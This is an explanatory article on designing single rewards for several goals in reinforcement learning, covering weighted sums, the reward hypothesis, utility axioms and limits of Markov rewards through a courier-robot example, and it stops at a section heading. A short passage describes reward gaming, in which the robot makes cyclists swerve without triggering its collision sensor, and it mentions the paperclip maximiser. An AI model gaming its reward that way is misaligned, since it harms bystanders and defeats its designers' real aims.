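# Designing one weighted reward for several goals, and the assumption that a perfect one exists

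## Rewards, several goals and the assumption of one right reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the system's behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have applied it to robots, lifts, power grids and board games, and AI companies use it to shape chatbots' answers.

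The reward for a game is easy to choose, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Most other jobs involve several goals that conflict. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Designers commonly score each goal separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results into one number. They assume, usually without saying so, that some choice of terms and weights would produce the balance they want. Researchers disagree about whether that is true, and they do not always mean the same thing by a "right" reward.

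### How reinforcement learning works

Researchers call the system that acts the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*; for a courier robot, the state might be its position, its battery charge, the parcels on board and the people nearby. The agent takes an *action*, such as braking or turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and a *reward function* gives the agent a number. If this number depends only on the latest step, it is a *Markov reward*. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*. Under a policy, the agent may always take the same action in a given state, or it may choose among several with set probabilities.

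The total reward over one run, from start to finish, is the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 after the fourth step adds 7.29 to the return. Designers of tasks with a fixed end typically leave the discount out. Because chance plays a part, one policy can produce a different return on every run. The goal of training is therefore to raise the expected return, V = E[G], the average over very many runs.

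Most standard algorithms rely on G being a plain sum. The value of a state then equals the expected reward from the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This relation, called the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm improve its estimates one step at a time, without waiting for the run to end. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) points out that these algorithms can't be used when goals are combined in a way that makes G no longer a sum.

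### Several goals at once

A designer with several goals can write a *component reward* for each. The reward at each step is then a *vector* (a list of numbers) instead of a *scalar* (a single number). A run has a list of totals (G₁, …, Gₙ), one per goal, and a policy has a list of expected totals (V₁, …, Vₙ). *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), a paper on planning with several goals, calls the first list the multi-objective return and the second the multi-objective value.

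Take a courier robot with two goals, making deliveries and keeping the people around it safe. Suppose that only three policies are open to it:

| Policy | Deliveries | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Higher is better in both columns, and every run of a policy gives the same totals. With a single goal, any two policies can be ranked. Here A scores higher on deliveries and B scores higher on safety, so the table alone doesn't determine which policy is better overall.

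A designer can still rule out some policies. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A fourth courier policy with totals (3, 4) could be ruled out because B matches it on safety and makes one more delivery. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the *Pareto front*, and A, B and C are all on it. To choose among them, the designer has to judge how many deliveries a unit of safety is worth.

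*Scalarisation* means turning the several components into one number, and the usual way to do it is the *weighted sum*:

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

The weights are positive and by convention add up to 1. Part of the formula's appeal is that weighting and adding the components at every step, then totaling the results, gives the same answer as totaling each component first and weighting afterwards. So the designer can combine the components into one number per step and use an ordinary algorithm.

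Other rules do not have this property. Suppose the rule is to take the lower of the two scores, and a run has two steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0). The totals are (3, 3), so the rule gives 3. Applying the rule to each step and adding the results gives 0 + 0 = 0. Roijers and colleagues use the same pair of rewards with a more elaborate rule and find the same kind of gap.

In practice, designers arrive at a single reward by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The designer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power output at each step and a negative reward for each step in which farmers are short of water. The designer then trains the agent, watches what it does, changes the numbers and trains it again until its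 behaviour looks acceptable.

### Averaging before or after combining

A designer who uses any rule other than a weighted sum has one more choice to make: whether to combine the goals after averaging over runs, or to combine them within each run and average the results. Write u for the combining rule. The *average criterion* applies u to the average totals:

u(E[G₁], …, E[Gₙ])

The *per-run criterion* applies u to the totals of each run and averages what comes out:

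E[u(G₁, …, Gₙ)]

The literature calls these scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR).

Hayes and colleagues explain the difference with a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days can make up for late ones, so the commuter can judge a route by its average time. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. The two criteria can lead to different choices, as some invented numbers show. One route takes 30 minutes every morning. Another takes 15 minutes on half of all mornings and 41 on the rest, an average of 28. If any journey over 40 minutes brings a fine, the second route is better under the average criterion, because its average is below the 40-minute limit and shorter than the first route's 30 minutes. Under the per-run criterion the first route is better, because the second brings a fine on half of all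 mornings.

Medical treatment is a more serious example, because a patient goes through it once and doesn't benefit from the average over other patients.

The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum. Under other rules, they can lead to quite different policies, and the per-run criterion is harder to train for because the value of the next reward depends on the rewards already collected in that run, which breaks the Bellman equation. When Hayes and colleagues wrote, most work on reinforcement learning with several goals had used the average criterion, regardless of which one suited the application.

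### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's classic textbook, proposed a well-known general form of the assumption that one number is enough. He called it the *reward hypothesis*, and Bowling and colleagues trace it to 2004. According to the hypothesis, anything people mean by a goal or a purpose can sensibly be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

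Many researchers treat this hypothesis more as a starting point than as a claim to test. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis, the working assumption in computer science about what any machine could compute. They credit the reward hypothesis with leading to many of the field's best results and ask colleagues to keep in mind what it rules out. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several rewards from human feedback, still calls the hypothesis a key premise of modern reinforcement learning. Ordinary chatbot training also relies on this premise. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and developers turn the comparisons into one scalar reward, whatever mixture of reasons people had for their preferences.

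Roijers and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that problems with several goals exist, but a designer can always convert them into problems with a single goal. The designer chooses a scalarisation, then finds a step-by-step reward whose expected total under each policy equals that policy's scalarised value. Sutton may hold the stronger view that problems with several goals don't exist. In a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall him telling them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They are reporting from memory a remark they disagree with, so the conversion reading is the one worth testing.

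Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which set off the sharpest exchange on the subject. The paper proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The paper addresses the case of several goals only briefly, stating that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and classing multi-objective learning among the specialised problems whose solutions do not usually generalise.

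Silver and colleagues note in a footnote that their claim differs from Sutton's because theirs is about where abilities come from. They suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter for this, since many different rewards in a rich environment would require similar skills. The difference matters to a designer because, even if they are right, there may be no available reward that produces the balance of deliveries and safety a courier company wants. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, have since predicted that new agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. If so, omissions from those agents' rewards will matter more.

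### The case against a single number

Vamplew and colleagues respond to the point about generality by arguing that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. An agent built for many rewards can also handle a single reward, but an agent that receives only the sum of several rewards cannot recover the individual values.

This is plainly right mathematically, but it settles less than it seems to, because a robot can run only one policy at a time, and picking that policy means ranking it above the others. Roijers and colleagues base their framework on the premise that some scalar utility, perhaps only in the user's head, determines this choice before anything runs. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that their preferred agents scalarise, but internally, after receiving the separate rewards. The disagreement is then about when the goals are combined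 into one number and what information is kept.

A good deal can survive. When preferences change, an agent that knows only the old sum has to learn a new policy from fresh experience, while an agent that has learned about each goal separately may be able to switch at once. The price is heavier computation and less mature software. Vamplew and colleagues put multi-objective work at under 1% of reinforcement learning research when they wrote. (Vamplew and Dazeley are also co-authors of both surveys cited above, so the main critics of the scalar reward are people who build the alternative.)

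Their second objection is that maximising a simple reward could be dangerous. To illustrate how much such a reward can achieve, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects and, in the process, might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a powerful machine with no goal except making paperclips does catastrophic harm. The worry is reasonable, but it counts against having one goal more than against having one number, because a designer could add a penalty for harm to the pebble reward and still give the agent a scalar. To reject that fix, the critics need their further claims that good weights are hard to find and that no weights exist for some policies.

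The same critics, with a wider group of collaborators, also appeal to biology. Animals act on hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, and these drives differ in urgency. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. The value of food to an animal also depends on how recently it ate. Fixed weights on each drive therefore seem to describe animal behavior poorly.

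Animals' many drives are weaker evidence against a single reward than they first appear. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), itself sceptical of the reward hypothesis, concedes that having many drives does not refute it. If hunger is part of the state, a single reward function can give more reward for food when the animal is hungry. The paper considers drives that act as limits harder to handle, such as gathering food while keeping the risk to survival within a limit. It also cites recent findings that individual dopamine neurons carry different, feature-specific signals, rather than the one uniform signal described in textbooks. These findings are about brains, and an engineer could still build a system that works differently.

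Defenders of the single reward can reply that all these drives came from evolution, which had one criterion. Silver and colleagues describe reproductive success as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence. The critics respond that this confuses a process with its product. Evolution may favour whatever reproduces, but the animals it produces pursue food, warmth and sex, often with no representation of reproduction at all. An artificial agent with a scalar reward would have to restructure itself to acquire drives like these, and a designer who can write down the separate goals has little reason to wait for that. The critics admit that this is a practical argument and does not refute the hypothesis in theory. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* disputes the premise that evolution had one criterion, treating replication as a process with no scalar optimum.

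Even if the premise is sound, the example should not reassure a designer much. It suggests that selection on a single criterion can produce very capable creatures, but also that those creatures may end up pursuing something else.

### Three senses of a perfect reward

Much of this argument runs together different standards for a *global reward*, meaning one reward function that covers all the designer's goals in all situations. Such a reward could be perfect in any of three senses:

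1. It ranks every policy as the designer would.
2. Its best policy is one that the designer wants.
3. It keeps doing so in new environments and under the training method actually used.

Bowling and colleagues formalise sense 1. In their version of the reward hypothesis, one policy scores at least as well as another under the reward exactly when it ranks at least as high under the goal. Suppose the courier's designer likes B best, then C, then A. A perfect reward in sense 1 has to reproduce that whole order, including the order of C and A, the two policies the designer would rather avoid.

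Sense 2 is weaker and requires only that B rank first. Silver and colleagues mean something like this when they write that, in principle, a designer can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward to induce it. The ranking of the other policies still matters, even though the robot will run only one, because training often stops short of the best policy. If the reward ranks A second and the algorithm never finds B, the company gets the reckless courier. Whether a reward of either kind exists for a given goal is partly a mathematical question, and there are proofs on both sides.

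Someone deploying a robot needs sense 3, which is also the furthest from anything a proof about preferences could establish. Bowling and colleagues cover part of it. They define goals as preferences over histories, the sequences of what an agent observes and does, without reference to any one environment, so a reward that fits those preferences is not tied to the training environment. This assumes that the designer has settled preferences about every possible history, including those with situations nobody has thought of.

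A real safety term is cruder than that. Suppose the courier robot's safety term counts collisions registered by a bumper sensor. In a warehouse, the count may track safety well. On a street, the robot can force cyclists to swerve without registering a collision. This is *reward gaming*, which means scoring well on the reward while serving the designer's real aim badly. The learning algorithm can fail separately, by settling on a poor policy even though the reward ranks a better one higher. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis allows for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, but the courier's designer has to train with an existing one.

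## Checking whether any single reward can express the balance you want

Before choosing any weights, the courier robot's designer can find out whether any reward would rank the robot's policies as the company does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked on a similar problem in economics in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some number, which economists call a *utility*. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, under which a designer can split that number into rewards given at each step.

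### Four conditions on preferences

The conditions apply to preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of possible histories, each with a probability. Every policy amounts to a lottery, because chance affects how a run turns out. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good. Faced with ten deliveries and a bruised pedestrian on one side and four deliveries and no bruises on the other, the designer may declare a tie but may not decline to answer.
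- *Transitivity.* Preferences don't run in circles. A designer who likes B better than C and C better than A must like B better than A.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
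- *Continuity.* If B is better than C and C is better than A, some gamble between B and A is exactly as good as C. The designer might be indifferent, for instance, between C for certain and a 70% chance of B with a 30% chance of A.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. In the fruit example, if it shows tails, the choice of coin made no difference, because both coins give chocolate. If it shows heads, the apple is better. Either way, there is no reason to prefer the banana coin.

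Continuity rules out goals that no amount of another goal can outweigh. A designer violates it if they believe no number of deliveries could make up for even the slightest chance of an injury. Few companies can hold that view consistently, because any robot that leaves the depot has some chance of hurting someone.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the four axioms hold exactly when each history h can be given a utility u(h) such that better lotteries always have higher average utility. These utilities have no fixed scale, so a designer can double all of them or add 5 to each without changing any preference. Abel and Ho (2026) draw the same conclusion about rewards in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, where a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

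These four axioms already guarantee a single reward of a kind. Write h·t for history h followed by one more step t, and let the reward for that step be the rise in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Over a run, the intermediate terms in these rewards cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole run minus that of the empty history, which the designer can set to 0. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard algorithms also expect a Markov reward.

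### The fifth condition

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show what can go wrong with only four axioms, using a state that an agent can reach by two routes and leave by two exits. The axioms allow a designer to prefer a different exit depending on the route. For example, a courier robot should perhaps leave a lobby by the service door if it came in through a muddy yard, and by the front door if it came in through a clean corridor. The robot then has to remember which way it came in. To rule this out, they add an axiom of *memorylessness*, under which putting the same past in front of two futures never changes which future is better.

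Bowling and colleagues use a closely related axiom, *temporal indifference*, which also fixes how strong the preference is. Write t·A for lottery A with step t placed in front of it. The axiom holds if each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

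The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture. A fair coin decides which of two runs takes place, and one of them has to begin with an extra minute at the charger. The designer must not care which run gets the extra minute, even if one is far better than the other.

Taking the utility of each gamble, multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

so a shared first step may shrink the gap between two futures, but by a factor that depends only on that step. Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of step t on its own. For any history h,

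u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The Bellman equation requires this form. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when a Markov reward r and a step-dependent discount γ represent the designer's preferences in this form. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

The theorem's conditions don't depend on the number of goals, so a Markov reward can exist for ten goals and fail to exist for one. The theorem allows the discount to change from step to step, but most training uses one fixed γ, which assumes a little more than the five axioms.

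If the axioms hold, an algorithm by Bowling and colleagues can also construct the reward. It sorts every possible single step, and every step taken twice in a row, from worst to best. For each one, it then finds the gamble between the best and the worst that is equally good, and it computes r and γ from the probabilities in those gambles. The running time is modest, but someone has to supply the comparisons. A robot with 1,000 possible observations and 10 actions has 10,000 steps, and sorting the resulting 20,000 items takes roughly a quarter of a million comparisons. That is too many questions to ask a courier company, so the practical use of the axioms is to find out when the search for a reward is hopeless.

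### Rules that no Markov reward can reproduce

Designers more often start with component rewards and a rule for combining them than with preferences over histories. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this case in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, using rules that rank all policies by the expected totals of the component rewards, V₁, …, Vₙ (the average criterion). They keep the states, actions and discount fixed and look for one Markov reward that produces the same ranking. Their first theorem shows that if any Markov reward produces it, some weighted sum of the components does too.

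If a designer has shown that no weights reproduce the ranking, no other formula for the reward at each step will reproduce it either, so the designer can stop looking for one.

A policy's expected total for any reward, component or global, is the sum over all state-action pairs of the pair's reward times how often the policy produces that pair, with later visits discounted. Every expected total is therefore a linear function of the same discounted visit counts. If the ranking of policies depends only on the component totals, two policies with equal component totals must also have equal global totals. Because all the totals are linear, this is possible only if the global total is a weighted sum of the component totals, possibly plus a constant.

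Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem about social choice that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi supposed that each member of a group has a utility function, that the group as a whole has one, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's result, component rewards take the place of the members' utilities. Their proof needed extra steps because a robot can have infinitely many possible histories and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

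The theorem excludes several rules that a sensible company might want. For each one, Skalse and Abate also identify degenerate cases in which a single reward still works:

| Rule | Courier version | Degenerate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Safety first, with deliveries only to break ties | Every other component is constant, or ranks policies in the same or exactly the opposite order |
| Best worst-case | Rank policies by the lower of the two totals | One component is never higher than any other |
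| Counting thresholds | One point for reaching 4 deliveries, one for reaching 4 on safety | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do |
| Maximising under a constraint | Most deliveries with safety at 4 or more | All policies meet the constraint, none exceed it, or both components rank policies identically |

A designer can seem to get round the theorem easily by requiring only that the right policy rank first, which is sense 2 of a perfect reward. The reward can then be 0 for every action that policy would take and −1 for every other action. This works for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and Skalse and Abate agree that the problem is "rather trivial" by this standard.

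They reject the standard because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, and a reward built around one ideal policy gives no assurance about the others. Bowling and colleagues instead object that if the goal is simply a given behaviour, the agent needs intelligence only to carry it out. A company that could list the correct action for every state wouldn't need to train the robot.

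The trick doesn't work for every policy. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the *only* best policy, because a mixture of actions can't have a higher expected return than the best action in it.

Still, requiring a reward to reproduce the whole ranking may be too strict. It does the company no harm if the reward misorders two very bad policies that training would never produce. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse a designer would do with the closest available Markov reward, and for many projects that matters more than whether a perfect match exists.

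Their other results show that even a single goal can be impossible to express with a Markov reward. A cautious designer with one goal may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. This preference is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since utility can rise more and more slowly as the return grows. But a Markov reward can't reproduce it in general, because Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs alike have returns that differ only in scale and by a constant. There are exceptions if the designer considers only the runs possible in one environment, such as one where the agent never revisits a state until the run is effectively over. But the designer would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward might not produce the same behaviour in another.

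A similar problem affects goals about what the robot *could* do, such as always being able to get back to its depot. In a known building, the designer can list the places the robot couldn't return from and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses this goal in every environment.

### A courier judged by its weaker goal

The best worst-case rule fails in different ways depending on when the designer takes averages. Suppose the company scores the courier's policies A, B and C by whichever total is smaller, deliveries or safety, and the robot may toss a fair coin before each run, following A on heads and C on tails.

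| Policy | Average totals | Score, average criterion | Score, per-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss ranks first on the average criterion, even though it always leads to one of the two worst policies. This breaks independence. A and C are equally good, so replacing A with C on one side of the coin should change nothing. Both sides would then lead to C, so the coin toss should be no better than C. Any utility function would put the coin toss halfway between A and C, so it can't be above both. No utility function over histories therefore fits the company's ranking, and even a reward that depends on the full history can't express it.

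No choice of weights reproduces the company's ranking either. A and C tie only if the weights are equal, and with equal weights A, C and the coin toss all score 5. B then comes last with 4, although the company ranks it second.

On the per-run criterion, B is best and the coin toss is worthless, because every run is either reckless or idle. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms now hold automatically, because the company averages a utility over runs, with each run's utility being the smaller of its two totals. But temporal indifference fails. Suppose one possible future adds a point of safety and another adds a delivery. Alone, each scores 0, so they are equally good. If a delivery comes before both, the first future gives one delivery and one point of safety, which scores 1, while the second gives two deliveries and no safety, which scores 0. The gap between their scores is now 1, which can't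 be obtained by multiplying the original gap of 0 by any discount factor.

The per-run designer can fix this by adding the running totals to the state. A robot with totals of (3, 5) gains a point from one more delivery, and a robot with totals of (5, 3) gains nothing. Once the state includes the totals, the reward again depends only on the latest step. However, the learning problem becomes larger. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 10, each original state becomes 121 states, one for each combination of totals.

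The company that prefers the coin toss may have a reasonable aim but be measuring it over the wrong period. If it cares about the monthly balance, it can treat the whole month as one run. Following A one day and C the next gives totals of (10, 10) over two days, or 5 and 5 a day, and this now counts as a single history with its own high utility. The preference then no longer violates independence, though the robot must keep track of its totals all month. The monthly balance may still be the wrong thing to care about, because a C day does nothing for a pedestrian whom the robot hit on the A day before.

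*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) offers another solution, which is to apply the axioms only to chance in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices. It does this to justify the bonuses that some algorithms add to the reward for varied behaviour, which conflict with the usual independence axiom. The same restriction would let a courier company value the robot's own coin toss. It would not help if traffic, instead of a coin, decided whether a day turned out like A or like C, because independence would still apply to that lottery, and the average criterion gives it a score of 5 as well.

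### Two small counterexamples

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) presents two kinds of goals that no Markov reward can express, in environments with only two states and two actions.

In one example, the designer accepts only the policy that takes the second action in the left-hand state and the first action in the right-hand state. But an agent that starts on the left and takes the second action there never reaches the right-hand state. A policy that differs only in its action on the right earns the same reward, so no reward function can rank the accepted policy above it.

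Bowling and colleagues say this case conflicts with their earlier assumption that preferences between policies come from preferences between the histories those policies produce. They don't count it as a failure of any axiom. Here the two policies produce identical histories. Their diagnosis seems right, but designers do have reason to care what a robot would do in an emergency that never comes up in training. On Bowling and colleagues' account, that concern is about other environments, where the emergency does happen and the histories differ.

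The other counterexample is a goal that requires consistency across states. Suppose a courier uses two corridors, and the company doesn't mind whether the courier keeps left or right as long as it's the same side in both. A reward that makes "left, left" and "right, right" both optimal must make left and right equally good in each corridor, so "left, right" is optimal too. The goal in the paper is for the agent to take *different* actions in the two states, but the logic is the same.

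Bowling and colleagues trace this counterexample to temporal indifference. Which side is better in the second corridor depends on which side the robot chose in the first. As with running totals, the designer can fix this by adding the earlier choice to the state. A scalar reward can therefore express the goal in each counterexample, but not with the state as it stands, and a designer can easily overlook what the state leaves out.

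Abel and colleagues measured how common such failures are by testing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The exact rates matter little because random sets of policies are a poor stand-in for what companies want, but the failures aren't confined to contrived cases.

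The test may be more useful to a designer than the rates. For a small environment that the designer can describe completely, Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, to search for a reward that puts every acceptable policy ahead of these near alternatives by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

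A test of this procedure used a standard grid of 4 by 3 squares with a goal, a fire and a floor on which the agent slips 35% of the time. The designer accepted only two policies, both very cautious near the fire. In results averaged over 50 runs, a common learning algorithm quickly found one of the two when trained with the reward the procedure produced. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that were close to the accepted ones but not quite the same.

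Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. The procedure can check a set of environments together only if they are known in advance, so a company that doesn't know where its robot will work can't use it to confirm that one reward will suit all those places.

### Constraints and priorities

Suppose the company wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping average safety at or above a set level. In his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári presents this kind of goal as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. He remarks that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives.

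Bowling and colleagues reply with an example in which an agent chooses L or R twice. The first reward is the one to maximise, and the average of the second must not fall below 0. Bowling and colleagues give the totals as follows:

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even mix of RL and RR averages 0.5 on the first reward and 0 on the second, so it meets the constraint. LL doesn't, so the mix is better. Combining each of them half-and-half with RR gives (0.25, 0.5) for the mix and (0.5, 0) for LL. Both now meet the constraint, and the combination made from LL is better because its first reward is higher. This reversal of the preference violates independence.

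The goal breaks continuity as well. The even mix of RL and RR, at (0.5, 0), is better than an even mix of LR and RR, at (0, 0), and both are better than LL. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and the worst of these to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any chance of LL, however small, pulls the average of the second reward below 0 and makes the gamble unacceptable. (The published version of this argument uses RR as the unacceptable outcome, although by the table RR meets the constraint. With LL in its place the argument works.)

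These problems come from applying the constraint to an average. If a company instead subtracts 100 points from any run in which safety falls below the required level, each run has an ordinary utility, and the company's preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But enough deliveries could then justify a small chance of such a run, which may be what the company wanted a constraint to prevent.

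A priority order departs less from the axioms, because it gives up only continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences satisfying the other three axioms correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority, where a later one counts only if all the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to sequential decisions with memoryless preferences and identify a condition under which the designer needs two numbers instead of one. They find that the best policies under a priority order, unlike those under a constraint, keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies. Algorithms exist for training with either a priority order or a constraint.

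### Confused goals or over-strict axioms

One response is that a goal that breaks the axioms is confused and the designer should fix it. The example with L and R supports that view. At the outset, the designer prefers the gamble between LL and RR to the gamble between the RL–RR mix and RR. Suppose the coin then rules out RR. The designer must now choose between LL and the mix and, considering only what can still happen, prefers the mix. Acting on that preference means abandoning the plan halfway, although nothing unexpected has happened. The designer can stick to the plan only by giving credit for a safe run that did not happen.

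Decades of psychological experiments have shown that people often break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people pursue a goal is separate from what the goal is. A person can choose badly between gambles and later recognize the mistake.

The opposite response is that the axioms are too demanding. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, makes this case mainly against completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared. A stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, Chang writes; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. It is similarly unclear what common scale could be used to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. The economist Robert Aumann objected to completeness in 1962 because it demands so much of the person who holds the preferences.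 Abel and colleagues also question independence, citing the Allais paradox, in which many people violate that axiom when choosing between gambles because they put a special value on certainty.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent, and a designer can tell the two apart by improving one option slightly. If the company is indifferent between A and C, adding one delivery to A should be enough to make it choose A. If it still can't decide, its lack of preference comes from not having compared A and C, rather than from judging them equal.

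A failure of completeness does less damage than a failure of independence. If the company has only left some comparisons open, a reward may well fit every judgement the company has made and fill in the rest. The risk is that nobody notices, and a weight someone chose without much thought determines how many deliveries a bruise is worth. If a firm preference violates independence, every possible reward conflicts with something the company wants. The company then has to change its mind or use something other than a reward, and the coin-toss example suggests first checking whether it has chosen the right unit to judge.

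Abel and Ho consider the question unsettled. They say that constrained, priority-ordered, risk-sensitive and "satisficing" goals can express more than a Markov reward can. A satisficing goal accepts any outcome that is good enough. They leave open which axioms a goal ought to satisfy.

### Questions for the designer

A designer doesn't need to prove anything to use these results. A few questions about concrete cases will expose most of the trouble:

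1. Can you name two realistic outcomes that you can neither rank nor call equal? Get someone with the authority to decide between them before a weight does it by default.
2. Would you be happy with a robot that is reckless on half its runs and useless on the other half, if the averages looked good? If so, try judging a week or a month as one run, and see whether you still want it.
3. Is there a harm for which you would accept no chance at all, whatever the benefit? If the answer survives the thought that every trip carries some risk, no finite weight will express it.
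4. Does the value of the next delivery depend on what has already happened today? Put whatever it depends on into the state.
5. Do you care about what the robot is able to do, as well as what it does? Expect to rewrite that part of the reward for each new site.
6. If training stops early, which mediocre policies might you end up with, and does the reward put them in the right order?

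## Choosing how to combine the goals into one number

A weighted sum is the easiest combining rule to train with, but for some policies no weights work. In the courier example, let w be the weight on deliveries and 1 − w the weight on safety. The three policies then score:

- A, with totals of (10, 0): 10w
- B, with totals of (4, 4): 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- C, with totals of (0, 10): 10(1 − w)

B never comes first because it always scores 4, while A scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more and C scores more than 5 when w is below 0.5. So no value of w will give a company both some deliveries and some safety. As w rises past 0.5, the robot will switch directly from idle to reckless.

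### Dents in the Pareto front

On a graph with deliveries along the bottom and safety up the side, policies with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the score means sliding that line outwards until it reaches the last policy. B lies inside the straight line from A to C, so the last policy is always A or C. If B's totals were (6, 6), it would lie outside that line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Weighted sums therefore miss policies in a concave region (a dent) of the Pareto front.

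The standard demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, a small test problem that Peter Vamplew and others introduced in 2008. A submarine searches a grid for treasure, and the two goals are to find something valuable and to take few steps. The grid has ten treasures, with the more valuable ones farther away, and each gives one outcome on the Pareto front. The nearest is worth 1 and takes 1 step, the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19, and one in between is worth 50 and takes 14.

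Suppose the designer wants the submarine to choose the treasure worth 50 and subtracts a fixed penalty for each step. For 50 to beat 124, the penalty has to be above 14.8 points, because the extra 74 points take only 5 more steps. For 50 to beat 1, the penalty has to be below 3.8 points, because the extra 49 points take 13 more steps. No penalty meets both conditions, and the other seven treasures in the middle have the same problem, so maximizing a weighted sum can lead only to the treasures worth 1 and 124.

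*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fundamental disadvantage of weighted sums, but only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

### Letting the robot toss a coin

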